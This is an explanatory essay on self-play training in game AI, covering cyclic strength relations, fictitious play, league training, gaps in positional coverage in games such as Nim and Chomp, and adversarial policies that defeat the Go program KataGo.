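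Small boards are a poor guide to the exact value of perfect play on larger ones. KataGo's 7-by-5 book uses a komi of 9 under Tromp–Taylor rules, while its 6-by-6 book uses 4, although the 6-by-6 board has just one more point. If these komi values make the games roughly even, moving first is worth more than twice as much on the 7-by-5 board. Small-board results are more useful as evidence about how self-play learns. Even on a board with less than a quarter of the full board's points, years of training and analysis have settled the common openings far better than the rarely played positions that branch off from them.

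## When beating the previous version is not improvement

Suppose player A wins 70% of its games against player B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 70% against A. A training process that starts with C and always looks for a player that beats the current one will find B, then A, then C again. Each new player would easily pass AlphaGo Zero's test of winning more than 55% of 400 games, even though the process has returned to the player it started with.

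Whether this cycle shows up in Elo ratings depends on which versions play each other. If all three play each other equally often, each scores 50% and they all get the same rating. If each version plays only its predecessor and scores 70%, the ratings rise by 147 points at every step. After 30 steps, the last player would be rated more than 4,400 points above the first, even though the two are identical.

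### Self-play in a game of pure cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write self-play as a short algorithm. Let φ(v, w) be positive if player v tends to beat player w, negative if v tends to lose, and zero if they are even. For example, φ can be v's win rate against w minus one half. The algorithm starts with any player v₁. At step t, it trains a new player, v_{t+1}, against a fixed v_t until the new player beats v_t by some minimum amount. The new player then becomes the next opponent. The algorithm returns the last player trained.

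This procedure compares v_{t+1} only with v_t. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it assumes a local improvement is also a global one, so that a player who beats v_t also beats every earlier version. This assumption holds if each player's strength is a single number and results depend only on the difference between the two players' numbers, as in Elo's model. In that case, training against one fixed opponent would also work in principle, because a player who beats that opponent more often is stronger. In practice, a learner that already wins nearly every game gets almost no training signal, and self-play avoids this problem by replacing the opponent.

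In their disc game, the assumption fails completely. Each player is a point in a disc, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the coordinates of v, measured from the centre. The formula means that each player beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. Over the whole disc, every player's wins and losses cancel out. A player at the centre draws with everyone.

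Suppose self-play starts at the point (x, y) and takes small training steps of size η in the direction that raises φ fastest. Each step moves the player to

(x + ηy, y − ηx)

The new version always beats the old one by η(x² + y²), but the update only moves it clockwise and multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + η²). The player spirals outward to the rim, then circles along it. The most any opponent can gain against the player is proportional to its distance from the centre, so it becomes more exploitable as it spirals outward, even though it beats its predecessor every time.

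### Strength and cycles in the same table

Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any φ is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part of a pairing is the difference between the two players' average results against the whole group, where a player's game against itself counts as even. The cyclic part is whatever remains.

Suppose C now beats A in only 55% of games, while the other two pairings stay at 70%. A then averages 55% against the group, B 50% and C 45%.

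| Pairing | First player's win rate | Points above 50% | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| B against C | 70% | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| C against A | 55% | +5 | −10 | +15 |

A is the best of the three on average and C is the worst, but C still beats A. If a training step replaces A with C, the new version beats the previous one but is weaker against the group.

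The split depends on which players are in the group. If nobody had found C, A would simply look stronger than B. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems outclassed may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet. Likewise, a Go network that beats all its predecessors could lose to an undiscovered opponent that some of those predecessors can beat.

### Training against the whole past

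One remedy is to train against earlier versions as well as the latest. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new strategy is the best response to the average of all the earlier ones.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock, then always plays the move that does best against the record of its own past moves, switching only when another move is strictly better. It plays three papers, six scissors, nine rocks, twelve papers, and so on. After 10 rounds, the record contains 1 rock, 3 papers and 6 scissors. An opponent who always played rock against someone choosing moves at random in these proportions would average 0.3 more wins than losses per game. After 109 rounds, the counts are 28, 36 and 45, and the advantage falls to 0.08. After about 10,000 rounds, it is below 0.01.

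Fictitious play has a convergence guarantee for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, if the game is small enough to write as a table of strategies. The average over past strategies approaches one that no opponent can exploit, but the latest strategy may remain exploitable. In the example, the latest strategy is always pure rock, pure paper or pure scissors, so anyone who knows which one can beat it every time. To benefit from the guarantee, the player has to remember its whole history and pick a past strategy at random for each game.

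Large systems do not meet these conditions. The guarantee requires an exact best response in every round, but training a network yields at most an improved one. The table is also too large to write down. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of different complete strategies for tic-tac-toe alone at more than 10^567. Convergence can also be slow. In rock-paper-scissors, halving the opponent's advantage takes about four times as many rounds. Those extra rounds take little computation in rock-paper-scissors, but a lot when every round means training a network.

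Balduzzi and colleagues tested an approximate version in Colonel Blotto, a game where two players each secretly divide ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Dividing the coins 5–5–0 beats 2–4–4, which beats 6–3–1, which beats 5–5–0. With the same amount of training, the final player from self-play did worse than groups of players trained against a mixture of earlier versions. The best method trained each useful player only against opponents it already beat or tied, which encourages players to specialise in different ways.

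Some of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding its earlier players. When the researchers counted every player it had produced, self-play in Blotto slightly outperformed the version of fictitious play. In a second game, Differentiable Lotto, it still came last, but by a smaller margin than before.

### Wide in the middle, narrow at the top

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full-board Go also contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones in its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other resigns. The list of winners can follow any pattern, including a cycle. No sensible training process would produce such players, so the premise about transitivity can only apply to the players that training does produce.

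Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents strength, and the width at each height represents how many players of that strength beat one another in cycles. The middle is wide because players of middling strength have many different weaknesses, so style matters a lot there. The top narrows because stronger players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. The bottom is also narrow, because losing to everyone takes skill too. In Go, the tip certainly exists. Nobody can beat a perfect player over a pair of games with the colours swapped, so a perfect player cannot belong to a cycle.

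The researchers tested the idea on nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3-by-3 board, Go and Quoridor each on both 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and the video game StarCraft II. For each board game, they created about 1,000 players by running conventional search programs at different depths, including some that tried to lose. They calculated the result of every pairing and sorted the players into clusters. The top cluster is the set of players in an equilibrium mixture, which is a mixture that no single player in the group beats on average. They then removed this cluster and repeated the procedure with the remaining players. A large cluster means many different players are needed to cover one another's weaknesses.

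In all nine games the clusters were largest among players of middling strength. Some small cycles remained near the top, even in 3-by-3 Go. For StarCraft II the researchers used 900 players from the training of one program, and caution that the result may reflect that program more than the game. In another game, Blotto, the clusters kept growing toward the top, and a tiny three-card form of poker seemed to behave similarly.

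This evidence is a weak guide to where KataGo stands. On a 3-by-3 board, a conventional search can come close to perfect play, so the strongest players in the experiment were probably near the tip. On the full board, KataGo could be superhuman and still be in a wide part of the spinning top. Adversaries are evidence that cycles persist at superhuman strength (see *How weak players beat superhuman Go programs*). Go still clearly has a large transitive part, since AlphaGo Zero trained only on games against itself and beat AlphaGo Master, which had no part in that training.

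### How many opponents to remember

The spinning top also suggests how many past versions a program should train against. In a simplified model, Czarnecki and colleagues divide all players into layers. Every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. The program keeps a fixed number of opponents. In each round it finds a player that beats all of them and replaces one of the old ones with it.

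If the program keeps only C from the three-player circle in memory, B is an acceptable successor, and the cycle continues. If it keeps all three, no member of the circle can beat them all, so the next player has to come from a higher layer. In general, progress is certain if the memory holds at least as many players as the widest layer the program still has to pass through. The layers shrink toward the top, so a program that starts higher needs to keep fewer opponents in memory.

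They then simulated this kind of training with the players from their nine games. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest player that beat the remembered opponents on average. With a small memory, training got stuck in a cycle. With a larger one, it reached greater strength before that happened, and above a critical size it found the best players in almost every case. Remembering a single opponent was enough in a game that followed Elo's formula exactly, but no memory was large enough for the disc game.

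Calculating the critical size requires working out the whole game, so the model is more useful for explaining why AlphaGo Zero succeeded with a single opponent, the best network so far. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, a suitable network design or a start from human games can each place a program above the widest part of the spinning top. If they are right, search helps a program find better moves and also makes cycles less likely, because it keeps the program away from the weak players among whom most cycles occur.

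### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in games between people. They sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess, an online chess server, and added games from an older server. They grouped the players by rating, calculated each group's average result against every other group, and counted the cycles of three. In every year studied, the count peaked between ratings of 1,300 and 1,700 and fell toward both ends of the rating scale. When they repeated the simulated training with these groups as the players, it converged if the memory held at least 50 opponents.

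The result fits the spinning top, but the method may have produced part of it. Where two groups had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result that Elo ratings predict, and Elo predictions contain no cycles. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, and cycles peaked at the ratings where most players were. Neighbouring groups are also so evenly matched that chance can decide which comes out ahead, and a few chance results can make a cycle. But averaging over everyone with a similar rating hides cycles between individual styles. The study is therefore weak evidence that cycles become rarer among the strongest human players.

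### Clear winners and hidden information

StarCraft II and the board game Stratego have win conditions as exact and automatic as Go's, but in both games each player has information the other lacks. In StarCraft II, players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. In Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden from the opponent until it fights.

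Hidden information makes cycles harder to avoid. In Go, the best move is the one that leads to the most valuable position, but in Stratego, the value of a bluff depends on how often the player would make the same move without bluffing. Opponents can exploit a player who always bluffs or never does. Good play therefore requires some randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a program that always trains to beat its latest version may keep switching between these extremes.

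DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, replaced the single opponent with a league. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the league had three kinds of player for each of the game's three races. The main agents, meant for final testing, trained against themselves and everyone else. League exploiters also played everyone, to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), main exploiters trained to exploit the main agents' weaknesses, which the main agents then had to fix. AlphaStar also used a modified form of fictitious play that chose opponents by win rate instead of drawing equally from past players.

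AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, above 99.8% of ranked human players, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). Its training league ran for 14 days with 16 of Google's specialised chips for each agent. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* concludes that self-play alone was not enough to produce strong players in StarCraft II. Cycles were probably not the only reason. AlphaStar had no search and reached Grandmaster level only when training began with human games, so it may also have had trouble discovering good play from random moves.

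*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch and reached human expert level. Zhang and colleagues say it ranked third among players on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues say in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that this earlier effort cost millions of dollars. Their program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time.

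Ataraxos has no league and does not average over past strategies. Instead, its training damps the cycles, and the disc game helps to explain how. Suppose every training step also pulls the player toward the centre with a strength λ. The squared distance from the centre is then multiplied at each step by

(1 − ηλ)² + η²

With a step size of η = 0.1 and no pull, each step multiplies the player's squared distance from the one unexploitable strategy by 1.01, so the player spirals outward. With a pull of λ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.99, and the player spirals inward to that strategy. With larger steps (η = 0.3), the same pull is too weak, and the player moves outward again.

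Sokota and colleagues pull Ataraxos toward random moves in a similar way. Random play is far from perfect play in Stratego, so a constant pull would eventually hold the program back. They weaken the pull during training and reduce the size of the steps along with it. When they weakened it too slowly, the program's play stayed underdeveloped. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost variety, which left it less able to learn and often easy to exploit.

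Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 high-end graphics chips and played 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. It also learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, which let it search ahead during real games. The match gave Niemeijer a fair chance to find weaknesses, since the 20 games took three weeks and he knew the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Even so, 20 games against one person are a much weaker test of exploitability than games against a program trained to beat Ataraxos.

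AlphaStar and Ataraxos are good evidence that Go's clear win condition cannot by itself explain why simple self-play worked in Go. Winning is just as clearly defined in their games, yet both programs needed protection against cycles. But hidden information does not always require a league or strong damping. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. They used plain self-play and rewarded only winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics cards, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It played best using a moving average of its network weights from recent training, which may reduce some of the back-and-forth between versions. The researchers do not report how it would do against an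 opponent trained only to beat it.

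## Which positions self-play visits and which it misses

The fifth premise is that self-play games reach the positions that matter. Sceptics answer that self-play brings gains only within the distribution it explores. One reading of this is that a program never gets away from the kind of positions it starts with. In Go this is false, because AlphaGo Zero started with random games, which contain nothing like expert play, and went on to play at expert level.

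A better version of the objection is that the program learns reliably only about positions its play reaches, even though those positions change as it improves. AlphaGo Zero's success does not refute this, because a program could progress from random to superhuman play and still misjudge positions it never reached.

Not every gap of this kind matters. In *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis distinguish a champion from an expert. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds a best move in every legal position. A champion therefore doesn't need to know how to play positions that its own moves prevent. Suppose a game lasts 20 turns with 10 legal moves on each. There are 10^20 ways to play it, but if one player has a fixed reply to everything, only 10^10 can occur. A champion has to play well in all of those games.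 Self-play covers fewer still, because the opponent also moves like the program. The dangerous positions are the ones an opponent can force but the program would never choose when playing the opponent's side.

### How programs vary their training games

A program that always played its top-ranked move would repeat the same game until its network changed. AlphaGo Zero avoids this by choosing each of its first 30 moves at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits in the search. KataGo begins each game with moves drawn from the policy network, about 14 on average on the full board, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. After that it searches, raises each move's share of the visits to the power 1/T, and draws a move with probability proportional to the result. T falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the game. If two moves have 80% and 20% of the visits, KataGo plays the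 less visited one about 15% of the time when T is 0.8, but only 0.1% when T is 0.2.

Both programs also add noise to the network's move probabilities before a search. KataGo uses

P = 0.75 × P_network + 0.25 × η

where η is a random list of probabilities that puts most of its weight on a few moves. On an empty board, about seven random moves gain at least one percentage point each, and most of the others gain almost nothing. The noise applies only to the move the program is about to play, not to the replies it considers further down the search tree. KataGo also switches it off for the quick searches that make up three quarters of its turns.

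KataGo forces at least √(2 × P × N) visits on a noisy move, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of visits so far. For a move with a probability of 1% in a search of 1,000 visits, that is four or five. KataGo then subtracts these forced visits from the training target unless the move turned out to be good, so that the network does not learn to imitate the noise. In a comparison run of about two days, leaving out both steps made the program 53 Elo points weaker, and it took about 25% longer to reach the same strength.

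KataGo deliberately creates some unusual positions. In 5% of games, it considers 3 to 10 random moves early on, plays the one its network rates highest, and adjusts komi to make the game fair. In 2.5% of positions, it tries an alternative move on a side branch and trains on the best response. David Wu, KataGo's designer, writes that beyond a necessary minimum of variety, such measures very likely have "only a limited effect" on strength, though he did not test this in a separate run. He added them mainly so that amateurs could use KataGo to analyse their own games, which contain moves no strong program would play. Even if he is right about strength, better coverage could barely show in ratings, because rare mistakes hardly affect them.

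### Why stronger play can narrow the range

A strong program chooses among fewer moves than a beginner program, so its self-play games have less varied openings. A program that chooses evenly among three moves on each of the first 30 turns can produce about 200 trillion different openings. If it chooses between two moves on half of those turns and always plays its one preferred move on the rest, it can produce 2^15, or 32,768.

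Most of the moves a self-play program stops playing are bad, so dropping them is largely what it should learn to do. But the right answers to those moves also disappear from the training data. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games, so once both sides had avoided a mistake for more than 500,000 games, the data held no examples of how to punish it.

Random noise is a poor way to discover long plans. Suppose a plan needs five unusual moves by the same player, and noise gives each a 1% chance. The chance of all five is one in ten billion, so even with one opportunity per game, the plan would probably not appear in AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games. It becomes much more likely if, after one or two of the moves, the search rates the plan highly enough to continue it without noise, but this doesn't happen when a plan looks bad until its last move.

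### What search can repair during a game

A program can often play well in an unfamiliar position because it searches ahead before moving. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method, on a position with a forced checkmate in two moves. The program's neural network gave a knight move a probability of 61% and the winning queen sacrifice only 16%. The search found the mate after looking at 15 positions.

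How well search can correct the network's misjudgment of a move depends on how low a probability the network gives it. Suppose the current favourite has a value of +0.5, unvisited moves start at 0, and c is 1. Under the selection rule in *How search gives the network better moves to imitate*, the search first tries a neglected move when P × √N reaches about 0.5. This takes about 2,500 visits if the move's probability is 1%, 250,000 if it is 0.1%, and 25 million if it is 0.01%. Even then, the first visit helps only if the network evaluates the resulting position correctly or the search keeps returning to it.

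In another position, from a game between Leela Chess Zero and the conventional program Stockfish, White had a forced mate in five. Leela's network ranked the right first move second, at 16.5%, but its search had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say the older kind of search, which does not rely on a network to choose moves, would typically find it almost instantly. Leela's kind of search can therefore miss a winning line even when the network ranks the first move high, if the network ranks one of the later moves too low.

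### A Go problem from 1713

Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the strongest recognised player in Japan, compiled the Go problem collection *Igo Hatsuyoron* in 1713. Many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. Black moves first on a partly filled board, and the task is to find the result if both sides play perfectly. Some early choices take effect up to 100 moves later, and whole groups live or die by a single liberty. People have spent many years on the problem and published books about it without settling the answer.

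Ordinary Go programs almost completely failed to understand the problem, including the version of KataGo from June 2019. Wu described his attempt to change this on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he developed KataGo. He continued training that version for one week on the same 28 graphics cards, but changed where the games began:

| Starting position | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 30% |
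| The problem's first position | about 12% |
| Later positions, mostly from human solutions | about 58% |

The later positions also included some of KataGo's preferred lines from the first few days. Wu gave the program no human judgments about which moves were best or who was winning. He set komi near KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, so that winning required getting the score exactly right.

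During the week, KataGo repeatedly found known human variations and then revised its evaluations of them. It did not find the guzumi, one of the strangest moves in the main human solution, until the last few days. By the end it could distinguish fights that differed by a single liberty, and it had found apparent mistakes in some human side variations. It also proposed three new moves along the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, whereas KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2. Early human analysis supported the new moves but did not confirm them. KataGo still made large errors in some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of look-ahead steps to settle on the right move.

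The retrained program had the same kind of network and the same win condition. Wu changed a few other settings, such as giving more weight to positions where the network and the search disagreed, but the main difference was the starting positions. The network could evidently learn something that ordinary self-play had not taught it. This is strong evidence that self-play reliably teaches a program only about the kinds of positions its games reach.

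It is less clear how far the program could have got without human help. Some of the human starting positions probably came after the guzumi, so KataGo did not have to find that move before it could learn what followed. The three new moves show that it could go beyond the human solutions once it had relevant positions to start from. Wu did not know whether a program trained only from the problem's first position would explore enough to avoid getting stuck, and he did not repeat the experiment. He also left open whether there is a remedy that needs less computation than a full training run for each problem. The KataGo project later added positions from attacks on its programs to the training games (see *How weak players beat superhuman Go programs*).

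### Changing the mix of training games

Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, tested more general changes in fourteen board games, including Hex, Reversi and English draughts. They compared ordinary expert iteration with three modifications:

- Every game counts equally in training, however long it is, so long games no longer dominate.
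- The network trains more often on positions where its move probabilities differ most from the search's.
- A separate exploring player, trained to steer games toward such positions, has a 10% say in each move.

After 51 training games, a player trained with all three won 60% to 85% of its matches against the ordinary version in five of the fourteen games. In most of the others, the two were closer to even. After 200 training games, the average advantage was minor, and in two games the ordinary version was far ahead. Counting every game equally worked best, producing the top player in 9 of 28 cases (one for each side in each game), compared with 3 for ordinary training.

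The exploring player made results worse on average. It was the only one of the three changes that brought new positions into the games, as the other two reweighted positions the program had already reached. A position where the network disagrees with the search may be difficult without being important, and time spent on it leaves less time for other positions.

These experiments were tiny compared with KataGo's training and used simple pattern-based models instead of deep networks. Soemers and colleagues measured strength only against other players from the same study and two standard search programs. The results are better evidence about how fast a program learns than about whether it ends up with fewer blind spots.

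### Nim, where the winner is always clear

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The win condition is at least as clear as Go's, and mathematicians have known how to play perfectly since 1901. The method is to write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, any move that makes every count even is a winning move.

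Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five ones. Removing the heap of 9 changes the counts to zero, two, two and four, which are all even, so this move wins.

Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players always have the same moves available. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, and checked whether the value network could identify which player was winning. The last column of the table gives the score for always predicting that the player to move wins, calculated from the rules of Nim.

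| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct | Always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis treat a score of 90% as good and 50% as guessing. But nine in ten five-heap positions are wins for the player to move, so even 90% is weak evidence that the network understood the game. The low scores with more heaps may partly reflect which positions self-play visits. In self-play, the player to move wins in about half of the recorded positions, so the training data does not show that most possible positions are wins.

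With seven heaps, the policy network's first choice was hardly better than a random move. Even after more than 4 million look-ahead steps from the starting position, search failed to single out any of the three winning moves. Yet the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions had risen for much of the training before it levelled off.

Even the five-heap program badly misjudged some positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap. The network gave 97.4% to taking 8, which loses. The reported visit shares imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 steps and about nine times in 4.2 million. Presumably the network also misjudged the position after the winning move, so the search rarely tried that move again.

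Zhou and Riis blame the network more than the choice of training positions. Nim depends on parity, whether a count is odd or even, and changing a single counter can change which player is winning. When they replaced the five-heap network with a table that stored each position separately, about 80% of its move choices were correct, roughly twice the network's rate. The table improved as it visited more positions, so coverage mattered too, but the network did much worse with the same training procedure.

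They also gave each player separate heaps, which removes the parity problem, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. This second comparison is less convincing because the best strategy in the new game is to take one counter every turn, which almost any learner would find easier.

Go is probably easier in this respect, because the visible part of a partly covered Go board still gives useful information about who is winning, while covering part of a Nim position can leave no clue. Go scoring does involve parity, since the margin on a full board normally changes in steps of two. Wu found this pattern so hard for a network to learn that he gave KataGo the information directly, though he expected little effect on its strength. Nim is good evidence that a clear win condition is not enough for self-play to succeed, but weaker evidence about why a Go program would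 fail.

### Attempts to fix the problem

Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, argues that learning exact parity is infeasible for networks with limited numerical precision and noisy data. He proposes showing the network recent positions as well as the current one. If the counts were all even before the opponent moved, the player only has to undo the change. For example, when the opponent reduces a heap from 5 to 3, reducing another from 7 to 1 makes the counts even again. In the demonstration on Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page, a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn this rule. The rule helps a player who is already winning to keep the advantage, but not one who starts from an unfamiliar position and has no balanced position to restore.

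*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested the remedy on Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. Showing the network three positions instead of one did not help. On a 9-by-10 board, the share of correct moves fell from 61% to 48%, and on a 10-by-11 board it stayed at about 47%. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Chomp changes a whole area of the board, so there is no simple change to undo.

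They then gave the network a perfect solver's moves as extra training targets, but still generated the games by self-play. They tested the players in complete games against themselves and in positions reached by random moves. They ran the same tests on Connect Four, but left out the version that sees three positions.

| Game | Training | Correct in its own games | Correct in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
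| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 76.8% |

In five of the six rows, the player did worse in random positions than in its own games. The differences are rough estimates, because each test used only 34 to 56 random positions and complete games include many easy positions near the end. Some of the Connect Four errors may also be harmless, because the solver ranks faster wins above slower ones.

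Self-play also produced misleading training data. In Connect Four, a player whose position was lost against perfect play still won 14% of the time because the opponent later made a mistake. In those games, the result was correct under the rules but was the wrong label for the earlier position.

The solver-trained player on the 10-by-11 Chomp board made no mistakes in 60 complete games, but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play may never reach positions like those. But the opponent in all 60 games was the same program, so the games do not show whether a different opponent could force it into a position it misplays.

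## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A weak Go player can beat KataGo by forcing it into positions it misplays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe two adversaries they trained only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, but the better one won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best human players.

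### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary using KataGo's own training method, except that it played every training game against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers had to run that network on positions of their choice, but they did not need access to its weights.

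The adversary's network started with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against a strong KataGo. The researchers therefore began with early KataGo networks and moved to a later one each time the adversary was winning often enough. Once it could beat the newest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The adversary's win rate puts a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, two perfect players average 0 over a pair of games with the colours swapped. An adversary that plays both colours equally often and wins a share w of its games averages

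w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

A win rate of 97.3% gives an average gain of 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. The true exploitability may be higher, because a better adversary could exist.

### Passing too early

The first adversary exploits Tromp–Taylor scoring, which does not remove dead stones. It secures one corner and scatters some stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo passes without capturing these dead stones, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. KataGo gets no points for the empty areas that touch the dead stones, while the adversary's corner counts in full, so the adversary wins.

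This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day), or 0.13% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat. But the attack works only if KataGo searches very little. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and only 15% when it assumed that KataGo played without search.

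Wang and colleagues then stopped the attack with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against the adversary. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly: it still won 461 of 1,000 games against the unmodified version when both used 2,048 visits. Because one extra rule can remove the mistake, this attack is weak evidence of a deeper problem with self-play.

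### Capturing a ring

The second adversary trained against KataGo with the passing rule in place and found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a chain that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to save the ring as its liberties run out. The adversary fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which decides the game. The researchers call this a cyclic attack.

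Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the defender in these positions only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. The small group has few liberties and no way to escape, and amateurs virtually always capture it in time. KataGo's value network typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often reverses this estimate only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

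Searching longer helps KataGo, but slowly. These are the cyclic adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With the passing rule, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the two played only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games, and giving it more did not help, so it does not win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

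Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put that at 14% of KataGo's training computation, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the share to 10%. Training a second KataGo would take as much computation as the first, and it would win about half its games against the original.

A person can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games, then played without computer help. On the KGS server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. In ordinary play, the world's top-ranked player received a two-stone handicap against KataGo.

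Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and a player that loses to amateurs should have won no games. People adapt better to other programs than the adversary does. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and others have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

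Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

### Stronger and easier to exploit

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Cycles in Go can therefore include even a superhuman program, so they occur at a higher level of skill than one might have hoped (see *When beating the previous version is not improvement*). This cycle alone does not refute the premise about transitivity, because that premise concerns successive versions of one program, and the adversary is not a version of KataGo.

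Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against networks from three stages of KataGo's training, all playing without search. It beat the newest network and one from about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against a much earlier one, even though the newest network is far stronger than the early one in ordinary games. The early network had a different weakness, which the adversary had learned to exploit at the start of its own training. That attack did not work well against the later networks, so KataGo's training removed one weakness while leaving or creating another.

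In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta report a similar mismatch in a controlled comparison. They trained two versions of AlphaZero for Go. One learned its value estimates from final results, as usual, and the other from its own estimates 25 moves later. The second version won about 77% of the games between them, a lead of 207 Elo. They then trained an opponent to exploit each version at 800 visits per move. The stronger version was easier to exploit, losing about 40% of its games to the opponent, compared with about 20% for the weaker version.

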